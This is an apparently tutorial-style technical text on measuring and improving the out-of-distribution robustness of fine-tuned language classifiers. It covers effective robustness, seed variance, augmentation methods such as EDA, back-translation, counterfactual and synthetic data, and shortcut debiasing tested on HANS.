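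HANS is an extreme case. Scores in five of its six main categories were fairly consistent, and natural shifts probably produce less variation than a test aimed at one shortcut. But the seed also affects scores on ordinary tests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points, over five seeds on RTE, another NLI dataset. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between LoRA runs that differed only in the seed was about twice the variance from testing on a finite sample of examples. Papers that give an error bar usually include only the sampling variance.

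If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and each method gets $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

With $s=2$ points and five runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so a two-point gain would be weak evidence. About eight runs per method would reduce the standard error to 1 point. The firm should estimate $s$ from accuracy on tweets rather than on in-distribution data, where McCoy and colleagues' runs scored almost identically.

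### Effective robustness

Among plainly fine-tuned models, those that score higher in distribution usually score higher out of distribution too. Effective robustness is a model's out-of-distribution score minus the score expected from its in-distribution score under this trend.

To compute it, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to models trained without any robustness method. They first put both accuracies on the logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This scale stretches the ends of the range, so that going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts as a larger step than going from 50% to 55%. With slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the OOD accuracy predicted for a model with ID accuracy $x$ is

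$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),$$

and the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\text{ER}(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

In the opening section, the first vendor's method scored 80% on reviews and 49% on tweets, and the second vendor's scored 93% and 52%. Suppose the firm has plainly fine-tuned several pretrained models on various amounts of review data, and the fitted line has $w=0.293$ and $b=-0.678$. For the second vendor, $\operatorname{logit}(0.93)=2.587$, and $0.293\times2.587-0.678=0.080$. The inverse logit of 0.080 is $1/(1+e^{-0.080})=0.520$, so the line predicts 52.0% on tweets. The method scored the same, so its effective robustness is zero, even though it labels more tweets correctly than the baseline. The table adds an invented third vendor.

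| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | ID minus OOD | Predicted OOD (%) | Effective robustness | OOD gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91 | 50 | 41 | 50.0 | 0 | n/a |
| First vendor | 80 | 49 | 31 | 43.2 | +5.8 | −1 |
| Second vendor | 93 | 52 | 41 | 52.0 | 0 | +2 |
| Third vendor | 91 | 54 | 37 | 50.0 | +4.0 | +4 |

The first vendor's method has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on tweets. To account for cases like this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the gain in OOD accuracy over the same model without the method. They say a useful method should be positive on both measures. Few of the image models they tested were positive on both, and none had large values of both.

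A firm that wants correctly labelled tweets should compare raw OOD accuracy, which is higher for the second vendor than for plain fine-tuning and lower for the first. Effective robustness matters more for judging whether a training procedure changes how models generalise, and the second vendor's figures give no evidence that its procedure does.

The measure depends on which models define the line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* uses fully fine-tuned models, which matches the definition here. The comparison is also harder to interpret when a method adds training data, because the usual formula relies on a single ID test set, a limitation that *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses. If a vendor adds film reviews to the training set, accuracy on product reviews reflects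 only part of what the model has learned, and gains from the extra data may be mistaken for gains from the method. The length of training also matters. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that pretrained image models had effective robustness midway through fine-tuning but lost most of it by the end.

Tests of rewording need a similar correction for overall skill. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models the same questions in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases and different worked examples. They counted an answer as robust only if it stayed the same in all 24. Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency, so a model that is more consistent than another may just be better at the task. But two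 models that scored within 1 point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were consistent on 78% and 56% of the examples. The experiment did not involve fine-tuning or natural shift.

### When the line is not straight

Effective robustness only makes sense if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy in some regular way. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents linear trends for a wide range of models, but also some shifts with no such trend. Yuan and colleagues tested the assumption on the BOSS datasets by varying model size, training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters, and found three patterns and one exception.

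| Pattern | Where it appeared | As ID scores rise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | sentiment, named entities, most toxicity tests | OOD scores rise steadily, but more slowly than ID scores |
| Piecewise linear | extractive question answering | OOD scores rise slowly, then quickly after a turning point |
| V-shaped | mainly NLI | OOD scores fall, then rise |
| Negative | CivilComments to AdvCivil | OOD scores fall |

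The piecewise pattern may be partly an effect of the scale, because Yuan and colleagues plotted raw scores. A straight line on the logit scale with slope 1 and intercept −2.5 turns ID scores of 50, 80 and 93 into OOD scores of about 8, 25 and 52. On raw axes, this also looks like slow growth followed by a sharp rise. Yuan and colleagues prefer the explanation that a model first learns shortcuts that work on SQuAD and acquires more general skill later. Both explanations could hold, but the bend alone does not favour theirs.

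Plotting accuracy on a logit scale cannot turn a V-shaped trend into a straight line, because the logit preserves the order of scores. For NLI, Yuan and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models learn to detect word overlap, which helps on MultiNLI and hurts elsewhere, and that stronger models learn to ignore it. This fits the results on HANS. In their main example, however, accuracy on the adversarial dataset ANLI stays between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so much of that V comes from models that could hardly do the task.

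The likely cause of the negative case is a shortcut that AdvCivil's edits break. A classifier that relies more on certain surface features does better on the original comments but worse on the edited ones.

ID and OOD accuracy can also be inversely related on data that nobody edited to fool a model. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten image networks on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. They varied the seed and the number of epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, longer training produced an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. When they pooled the networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, this relation disappeared. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five further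 datasets, including the arXiv dataset from Wild-Time, where models classify research papers from later years. In another group's published results, they noticed an inverse relation on three NLI benchmarks and a positive one on question answering.

They also proved that the trade-off can arise in a simple linear model. Suppose one feature has the same relation to the label everywhere and another is reliable only in the training data. Adding the unreliable feature lowers the ID loss and, if the shift is large enough, raises the OOD loss. For the firm, "refund" could be the unreliable feature.

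Mislabelled training data can make this worse. In experiments on Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that ID and OOD accuracy rise together when few labels are wrong but move in opposite directions when many are. Stopping training before the model had memorised the wrong labels restored the positive relation. Star ratings are also noisy labels, so the result may be relevant to them, although these experiments used images.

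If ID accuracy and target accuracy are inversely related, choosing settings by ID accuracy will discard the models that do best on the target. Teney and colleagues therefore object to studies that keep only the model with the highest ID score and then report no trade-off. The objection applies to DomainBed's first selection rule. It matters less for the overall result, because under oracle selection plain training averaged 68.9% and the best specialised method 69.4%. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested only the final checkpoint of each run, so they could have missed methods whose advantage appears earlier in training.

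Effective robustness on one test set is also a poor predictor of effective robustness on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo2 and OPT language models on several OOD sets throughout fine-tuning. They removed the part of each score that ID performance explained and measured how the remainders correlated across test sets. For any two sets, the correlation could be positive or negative, depending on the model.

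An experimenter should therefore plot the plainly fine-tuned models before fitting anything. If the points do not lie near a line, it is safer to compare the method directly with plainly fine-tuned models of about the same ID accuracy.

### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues have names for two of the differences in the earlier split between difficulty and shift. The source drop is the whole fall from ID to OOD accuracy, and the target drop is the cost of the shift alone. With $A(R\to T)$ again standing for training on reviews and testing on tweets,

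$$\text{source drop}=A(R\to R)-A(R\to T),\qquad \text{target drop}=A(T\to T)-A(R\to T).$$

The source drop and the target drop can have opposite signs. If a model scores 90 in its training domain and 75 in a new domain, where a model trained on that new domain would score only 70, the source drop is 15 but the target drop is −5.

In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, much of the variation in source drop came from differences in how hard the domains were. For fine-tuned models on NLI, these differences accounted for 83% of the variance in source drop and 6% of that in target drop. For sentiment, the figures were 34% and 8%.

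If $A(T\to T)$ comes from one fixed reference model, the method with the higher OOD accuracy on a given shift always has the smaller target drop. The target drop therefore adds nothing to raw OOD accuracy when comparing two methods on that shift, but it does show how much room for improvement remains.

Like the first vendor's method, real methods can shrink the source drop by doing worse in distribution. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, one ensemble-based method scored 50.7% on Amazon reviews, where plain fine-tuning scored 90.9%. The ensemble averaged 53.4% over the three OOD sentiment sets, so it had no source drop. Plain fine-tuning dropped by 33.5 points but still averaged higher, at 57.5%. On the tweets alone, the ensemble beat plain fine-tuning by 5.1 points, so someone reporting only that set could have claimed a higher OOD score and no drop. Conversely, Calderon and colleagues found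 that more fine-tuning data improved both in-distribution and OOD scores on text-generation tasks but widened the gap between them.

### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Did plain fine-tuning start from the same pretrained model and the same training data, and did it get its own search with as many trials? If its settings come from an earlier paper, a gain of a few points may come from tuning alone.
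2. Which data determined the settings and the stopping point? If the answer is the OOD test set, treat the score as an optimistic estimate, and ignore the comparison unless the baseline had the same access.
3. How many runs stand behind each number, and is the gain at least twice its standard error? Be suspicious of a paper that reports only the best run.
4. Does the paper give ID and OOD scores for the same models? A smaller gap on its own is not evidence of anything useful.
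5. If the paper claims robustness and not just accuracy, does the method beat plainly fine-tuned models with the same ID accuracy? Look for a plot of those models, and check that they follow a regular trend.
6. Does the gain appear on several OOD sets, including one that resembles the intended use? Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one shortcut benchmark did poorly on another, and they advise choosing a method by the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.
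7. Is the raw OOD gain worth the extra cost, compared with spending the same money on a better pretrained model or more labelled data?

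## Changing the training data

Some robustness methods edit, translate, generate or select the training texts, while the model still minimises its average loss. They work with any model, including those that a firm can fine-tune only through a provider's interface. Their common weakness is that a new text may no longer fit its label. Even when the label is right, the new text may differ from the original in ways that have little to do with the shift.

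### Random word edits

The cheapest method is EDA, short for "easy data augmentation". As Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, describe it, a program makes several copies of each training sentence and applies one randomly chosen operation to each copy:

- replace $n$ words with synonyms from a dictionary;
- insert synonyms of $n$ words at random positions;
- swap two random words, $n$ times;
- delete each word with probability $p$.

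The number of changes is $n=\alpha l$, where $l$ is the sentence length, and $p$ equals $\alpha$. Wei and Zou recommend $\alpha=0.1$ and four copies per sentence for training sets of 5,000 examples or more. With $\alpha=0.1$, a 20-word sentence gets about two changes.

Every EDA copy keeps the label of the original, which is risky in NLI. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) includes a pair from SNLI, an NLI dataset built on image captions. The premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", the hypothesis is "The man has no glasses", and the label is "contradiction". If EDA deletes "no", the premise entails the hypothesis, but the copy is still labeled "contradiction". With four equally likely operations and $p=0.1$, this happens in 2.5% of the copies.

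Swapping words can teach the model to rely on word overlap, which is worse than just adding noise. Suppose the premise and the hypothesis both read "The doctor visited the lawyer", with the label "entailment". Swapping the two nouns in the hypothesis gives "The lawyer visited the doctor", as in the HANS example, but the new copy keeps the label "entailment", which is now wrong.

To check whether edited sentences keep their labels, Wei and Zou trained a recurrent network without augmentation on short statements of pros and cons, then plotted its internal vectors for test sentences and their edited copies. The copies lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence, because a network insensitive to "no" would also place the two versions of the glasses sentence close together. In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) avoid changing the label by inserting only punctuation marks, which keeps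 every word in its original order. They report better results than EDA on five classification datasets.

Wei and Zou first tested EDA on small networks without pretraining, using the same kind of text for training and testing. EDA raised average accuracy over five tasks from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT. EDA is one of the methods that Yuan and colleagues later found no better overall than plain fine-tuning on BOSS.

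Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and used EDA to double the training set. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.6% to 87.2%, while the average over ten OOD test categories rose from 61.7% to 63.1%. Nearly all of that rise came from the three HANS categories, which gained between 4 and 5 points each. HANS consists of constructed sentences, so the result is weak evidence about natural shift.

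Their question-answering experiment is closer to a natural shift. They trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six other datasets, counting only answers that matched the reference exactly. Editing the training questions with EDA changed the average score from 32.9% to 32.4%. Adding five more real question-answering datasets raised it to 42.7%. The extra datasets added far more text and new topics and question styles, whereas EDA only edited existing questions.

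### Back-translation

Back-translation uses one translation model to turn a training text into, say, French, and another to turn the French back into English. The result is usually fluent, whereas random edits often produce broken sentences. "This kettle is a joy" might come back as "This kettle is a pleasure", and the label "positive" would still be correct. The technique comes from machine translation, where it supplies artificial source sentences for real sentences in the target language (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025, *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*).

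Back-translation varies the wording and grammar of a review, but the output is still a review. A translation system may also replace slang with standard English, which would make the text less like a tweet. Back-translation errors can be harder to spot than EDA's, because a sentence that has lost a negation can still be fluent. For question answering, Gokhale and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Longpre and colleagues that found that back-translation had no significant effect on OOD performance.

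A variant called consistency training can use text without labels. The model learns to give the same prediction for a text and its back-translated version, so the firm could include unlabelled tweets, which would expose the model to the target source during fine-tuning. But the method cannot correct a mistake that the model makes on both versions. If the model classifies a complaint and its back-translation as "positive", its predictions are already consistent.

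### Edits that flip the label

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. For NLI, workers rewrote the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. "The man has no glasses" became "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. The rewritten texts are called counterfactuals because they show how the example would have looked under another label.

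The edits are meant to break shortcuts. Suppose 100 of the firm's reviews mention a refund, 90 of them negative and 10 positive. If editors flip the sentiment of all 100 and leave "refund" in place, the combined set has 100 negative and 100 positive mentions, so the word no longer predicts the label. Editing fewer reviews weakens the effect. If the editors rewrite only 10 of the 100, in the same proportions, the set has 91 negative and 19 positive mentions, so 83% of the reviews that mention a refund are still negative.

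Workers spent about five minutes revising each review. The study cost $10,778 and produced 2,440 revised reviews and 9,064 revised NLI pairs, so a firm could not cheaply revise 30,000 reviews this way.

Training on both original and revised examples greatly improved accuracy on the revised ones. A small recurrent network trained only on original reviews scored 79.3% on original test reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. BERT did better on revised reviews, but its accuracy on NLI fell by more than 30 points when it was trained on original pairs and tested on revised premises. Training on the combined data improved its accuracy on all the NLI test sets. The combined data also removed a known shortcut in SNLI. A classifier given only the hypothesis could label 69% of SNLI pairs correctly, but one trained on hypotheses from the combined data did about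 as well as random guessing.

These results show that the edits break particular correlations, but not that they improve performance under a natural shift. The revised test examples came from the same editing process as the revised training examples, so they are in-distribution for a model trained on both original and revised data. The combined training set was also larger than the original one.

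*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared models trained on the augmented SNLI data with models trained on similar amounts of unaugmented data. The counterfactuals did not improve generalisation, and in some cases they made models less robust to challenge examples. If ordinary examples cost the same as edited ones, spending the money on ordinary examples would therefore have produced OOD accuracy at least as high.

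Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that counterfactual augmentation falls short because the edits cover too few of the features that determine a label. Suppose a negative review reads "Terrible kettle, it leaked within a week", and an editor changes "Terrible" to "Lovely" and "leaked" to "boiled beautifully". The pair teaches the model that both expressions matter. But an editor in a hurry might write "Lovely kettle, even though it leaked within a week". Now "leaked" appears once under each label, and the model learns to ignore it. The model then has no basis for classifying a tweet that reads only "leaked within a week".

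The procedure therefore weakens every feature that editors leave unchanged, whether it is a shortcut or good evidence. It can also create new shortcuts if editors keep making the same edit, such as adding "not" to turn entailment into contradiction. The instruction to avoid unnecessary changes probably makes both problems worse.

One way to cover more features may be to keep more than one revision of each review. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review, and the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25%, so different editors picked different features. The published dataset keeps only one of the two revisions, chosen at random. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) instead used a language model to make looser edits, and found that these helped OOD sentiment classification more than minimal edits did. That fits the argument about coverage, though looser edits are also more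 likely to introduce unrelated changes.

### Text generated for the target domain

All the methods so far start from the training texts. A language model can instead write new examples in the style of the target. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) tried this with SNLI as the training data and MultiNLI, which covers several genres, as the target. They gave GPT-3 a short description of a genre, such as "Provide a sentence from a popular magazine article", but no examples from it. GPT-3 wrote a premise, then a hypothesis for each of the three labels. They generated 47,955 pairs for four genres.

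The generated labels were unreliable, since a hypothesis written to contradict a premise does not always do so. Stacey and Rei therefore discarded them and used distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger teacher. The teacher, BERT with 110 million parameters, had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each pair $n$ and label $c$, it gave a probability $q_{n,c}$, and the student adjusted its own probability $p_{n,c}$ to reduce

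$$\text{Loss}=\sum_{n}\sum_{c}\left(p_{n,c}-q_{n,c}\right)^2.$$

If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.5 to entailment and 0.4 to neutral, the student learns to divide its probability similarly. An ordinary label would train it towards full confidence in one answer. The student was TinyBERT, with 4.4 million parameters. The distillation results below are averages over ten seeds.

| Training of the student | SNLI test (%) | MultiNLI, mostly targeted genres (%) | MultiNLI, other genres (%) |
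|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI labels | 78.25 | 54.24 | 55.50 |
| SNLI labels, plus generated text with its generated labels | 78.18 | 45.55 | 46.47 |
| Distillation on SNLI | 80.34 | 55.82 | 57.69 |
| Distillation on SNLI and generated text | 80.51 | 57.17 | 59.94 |

Training on the generated text labeled with the teacher's probabilities raised accuracy by 1.35 points on the mostly targeted genres and 2.25 points on the others. Using the labels the text was generated from instead lowered accuracy by about 9 points on both groups. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only in-distribution validation scores would have missed the drop.

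The comparison does not show whether probabilities work better than single labels. A fuller test would have included a student trained on the teacher's most likely label for each generated pair. If that student also improved, the gain would be due to the teacher's accuracy rather than the uncertainty in its probabilities.

The larger gain on the other genres also doesn't suggest that targeting caused the improvement. SNLI consists of descriptions of photographs, so adding almost any other kind of text may help. The gains were also smaller when the student was stronger. With DeBERTa as both teacher and student, generated text added only 0.37 and 0.44 points to ordinary distillation.

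A firm using this method on tweets needs a teacher that labels tweets accurately. A teacher that labels only half of them correctly would mostly pass on its mistakes to the student. Stacey and Rei's teacher, by comparison, scored about 75% on MultiNLI, some 20 points above the student with ordinary training.

### Selecting harder examples

Another approach keeps the original texts but trains on only some of them. AFLite, one of the methods Gokhale and colleagues tested, trains many simple classifiers on small random subsets of the data and removes the examples they easily get right. The idea is that simple classifiers succeed by using shortcuts, so shortcuts should not be enough to get the remaining examples right.

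Keeping only the hardest 10% of SNLI raised RoBERTa's average OOD accuracy from 61.7% to 65.8% but lowered its SNLI accuracy from 89.6% to 62.6%. The whole OOD gain came from HANS, and the average over the other seven test categories fell slightly. In question answering, a similar filter that removed examples a model could answer without seeing the question lowered the average OOD score from 32.9% to 21.4%. Some of that loss presumably comes from discarding nine-tenths of the data. In Gokhale and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, however, random subsets gave higher OOD accuracy than filtered subsets of the same size.

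In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) used selection much more sparingly and on larger models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R through the companies' interfaces, using 10,000 SNLI examples and five random seeds per method. They tested each model on SNLI and 11 OOD datasets. They called an OOD dataset hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which gave six hard datasets and five standard ones.

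Plain fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's SNLI accuracy from 85.02% to 92.47% but lowered its average on the hard OOD sets from 64.75% to 59.62%. Gemini's SNLI accuracy rose from 82.39% to 92.61%, and its hard OOD average fell from 76.85% to 65.90%. On the standard sets, GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 83.03% to 79.63%, while Gemini's rose from 79.15% to 81.38%.

Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole loss. Before fine-tuning, the models saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step, while the fine-tuned models answered directly. The comparison therefore combines the effects of changing the weights and of removing the examples and reasoning, and it lacks an untuned model that answers directly. The definition of "hard" also slightly exaggerates GPT-4o-mini's loss. The first round of ANLI counts as hard only because accuracy on it dropped from 77.00% to 65.98% after fine-tuning. Without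 that set, the average loss is 4.0 points instead of 5.1.

Whatever its cause, this difference still matters to a practitioner choosing between the two ways of using the model. More data of the same kind did not reduce it. GPT-4o-mini's hard OOD average was 59.71% with 5,000 SNLI examples, 59.62% with 10,000 and 59.57% with 20,000.

### How much the changes recovered

Stacey and colleagues then kept the total at 10,000 and replaced up to 500 examples of each label, or at most 15% of the training set. They tried four ways of finding or making harder examples from the remaining SNLI data:

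- Uncertainty sampling ran the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unused pairs and selected those with the highest entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of label $c$. Entropy is highest when the model finds all three labels equally likely.
- Difficulty scoring had the model rate each pair from 1 to 10 and selected the highest-rated ones.
- Misclassified sampling selected pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong.
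- Concatenation joined three hypotheses about the same premise. The result was a contradiction if any part was a contradiction, neutral if any remaining part was neutral, and otherwise an entailment.

They also had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini write new pairs for their own training, in domains ranging from song lyrics to legal contracts. Command R, which was slower at generating text, trained on GPT-4o-mini's pairs. The simple versions of the data had one-sentence or four-sentence premises. For the complex version, the prompts asked for hypotheses that depended on several parts of a four-sentence premise. The model that wrote the pairs also labelled each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only those with eight matching labels.

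| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI (%) | Hard OOD (%) | Standard OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| 10,000 SNLI examples | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Random replacements | 92.55 | 59.51 | 79.16 |
| Misclassified examples | 92.32 | 59.39 | 78.62 |
| Concatenated hypotheses | 92.56 | 60.77 | 78.93 |
| Examples rated difficult | 92.66 | 60.46 | 79.92 |
| Uncertain examples | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 |
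| Short, simple synthetic data | 92.47 | 58.81 | 83.29 |
| Long, simple synthetic data | 92.53 | 58.43 | 82.46 |
| Long, complex synthetic data | 92.26 | 60.87 | 82.24 |

No variant regained the hard OOD accuracy that GPT-4o-mini had before fine-tuning. Uncertainty sampling recovered 1.45 of the 5.13 points lost, and complex synthetic data recovered 1.25. Simple synthetic data slightly lowered the hard average. On the standard sets, short synthetic examples recovered all 3.4 points lost, and complex ones recovered about three-quarters.

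Gemini showed a similar pattern, but its hard OOD average stayed further below its level before fine-tuning. Complex synthetic data raised that average from 65.90% to 68.72%, compared with 76.85% before fine-tuning, while short synthetic data lowered it to 64.40%. Both kinds raised the standard average to more than 83%, compared with 79.15% before fine-tuning. For Command R, both kinds of synthetic data lowered the hard average and raised the standard one.

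Most of the average gain from uncertain examples came from one test set. The gain was not statistically significant with five seeds, so Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20. It was then significant but smaller, at 0.94 points. About four-fifths of it came from COPA-NLI, which they had built from a template that asks which of two causes or effects is more likely. Accuracy on COPA-NLI rose from 56.45% to 60.89%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the other five hard test sets barely changed.

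Complex synthetic data helped GPT-4o-mini mainly on the three rounds of ANLI, by 2 to 3.4 points each. ANLI premises are usually short paragraphs, while SNLI premises are single captions, so training on longer premises is a likely reason for the gains.

Harder examples are also mislabeled more often. When the researchers inspected 50 examples per method, they disagreed with 4% of the labels in ordinary SNLI data, 24% of those from uncertainty sampling and 54% of those from misclassified sampling. These labeling errors probably explain why training on the model's own errors did not help. For the complex synthetic data, the agreement filter raised the hard OOD average from 58.61% to 60.87%.

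Matching the generated text to the test domain made little difference, as in Stacey and Rei's earlier experiment. Pairs written for MultiNLI's genres gave 87.79% on those genres, and pairs written for unrelated domains gave 87.88%. When the researchers trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI, short synthetic data no longer improved the standard average. MultiNLI already covers five genres, so synthetic variety seems to help most when the training data come from one narrow source, as the firm's reviews do. Nadăs and colleagues describe a matching pattern for classification, where generated examples help a great deal when added to 100 real ones and much less when added to 1,000.

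The choice of model mattered more than any of these changes. DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the full SNLI training set of about 550,000 examples, averaged 48.42% on the hard sets, 11 points below plainly fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. (The larger models may have met some of the test sets in pretraining.)

### Whether synthetic data strengthens shortcuts

A language model that relies on a shortcut might write training examples in which the shortcut works better than in real data. A model trained on those examples would rely on it more. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, using HANS to measure reliance on word overlap.

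Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned one copy of the model to write MultiNLI-style pairs and other copies to classify them. They first trained the classifiers on between 0 and 391,722 real examples, then trained each one further on up to 73,080 examples that were real, synthetic or deliberately biased. In the biased set, every entailment pair had full word overlap and no other pair did.

As expected, MultiNLI accuracy rose as HANS accuracy fell, but this pattern was clear only for the classifier that started with 20,000 examples. The classifier with the most real data also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not increase steadily as the synthetic set grew. In most settings, real data helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than synthetic data did. The biased set drove accuracy towards zero on HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut, so the experiment could detect the effect when it was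 strong.

The composition of the data explains the mild result. Full word overlap was more than twice as common among synthetic entailment pairs (3.9%) as among real ones (1.6%), but it was also more common under the other two labels. The shortcut was therefore only slightly more reliable in the synthetic data, where 92% of pairs with full overlap had the label "entailment", compared with 90% in the real data.

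This result is reassuring, but it covers only one shortcut and one generator. The generator had trained on MultiNLI, so the experiment does not cover a general-purpose model asked to write tweets, which might, for example, put an exclamation mark in nearly every positive tweet. A firm can check for this before training by comparing how often suspicious words and symbols appear under each label in the real and generated data.

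### A Polish safety classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) combined several of these methods in *Baszta*, an industrial project. They fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish model with 124 million parameters, to flag text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Most of their 26,248 training texts were statements, but the OOD test, Gadzi Język, consists of 520 prompts, most of them requests to a chatbot for something harmful. They therefore added 1,294 synthetic prompts, most of them written as commands.

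Their main measure was macro F1, the average over the five categories of a score that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags). Removing all synthetic data from one configuration lowered OOD macro F1 from 0.633 to 0.472, the largest drop among their ten ablations. The researchers had styled the synthetic prompts after this test, so the result supports generating text for a known target but does not show that the data would help on an unknown one.

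Two changes to the training procedure raised ID scores and lowered OOD scores. One weighted harmful examples from rare categories more heavily in the loss. The other was mean pooling, which classifies each text using the average of its token vectors instead of the vector of one special token.

| Version | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.9111 | 0.699 |
| Extra weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 |
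| Mean pooling | 0.9138 | 0.606 |

Choosing by ID score would have selected the version that did worst on the OOD test. But the evidence for a real trade-off is weak. The ID scores differ by less than 0.003, and the 95% interval for the original recipe's OOD score runs from 0.493 to 0.797. Of the 520 test prompts, 505 count as crime and only four as vulgar, so a few predictions can change the macro average a lot. Górski and colleagues had also used this test to choose their best model. On four other Polish benchmarks, the version with extra weights did better on one, worse on two and about the same on the fourth.

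Pooling public datasets can also put test examples into the training data, as happened in this project. An exact-text search of the training data found 899 of the 900 test examples from PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark that would have suited the evaluation well. The classifier scored 0.997 F1 at detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard, but Górski and colleagues excluded the result as memorisation. The same search found no exact copies of examples from Gadzi Język, though it could not have detected paraphrases.

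## Training against known shortcuts

Developers who know which shortcut a model is likely to learn can adjust how much each training example counts without editing its text. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much developers must know about the shortcut beforehand. With all of these methods, a model that stops using one shortcut may start using another.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

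One shortcut in NLI is the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. The rule fails when the words change places, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the lawyer.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested how often MultiNLI supports the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. In the training set, 2,158 pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The paper also introduced HANS, a dataset that tests this rule and two narrower ones: that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, and that it entails any complete clause inside it. The clause rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

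HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 100% on that half and 0% on the other. BERT-base fine-tuned on MultiNLI came close to this pattern. It was nearly perfect on the entailment half, but it misclassified every pair in which the subject and object swap places.

HANS is therefore a good diagnostic of which rule a model is following but, as noted earlier, weak evidence about natural text.

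### Product of experts

One way to discourage the shortcut is to train the main model alongside a second model that already uses it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a small linear classifier on five measures of word overlap. They then froze it and combined its probabilities with those of the main model. If the biased classifier gives label $c$ the probability $b_c$ and the main model gives it $p_c$, the combined probability is

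$$\hat p_c=\frac{p_c\,b_c}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}.$$

The loss uses the combined prediction $\hat p$, called a product of experts, but training changes only the main model's weights. The developer then discards the biased classifier and uses the main model alone.

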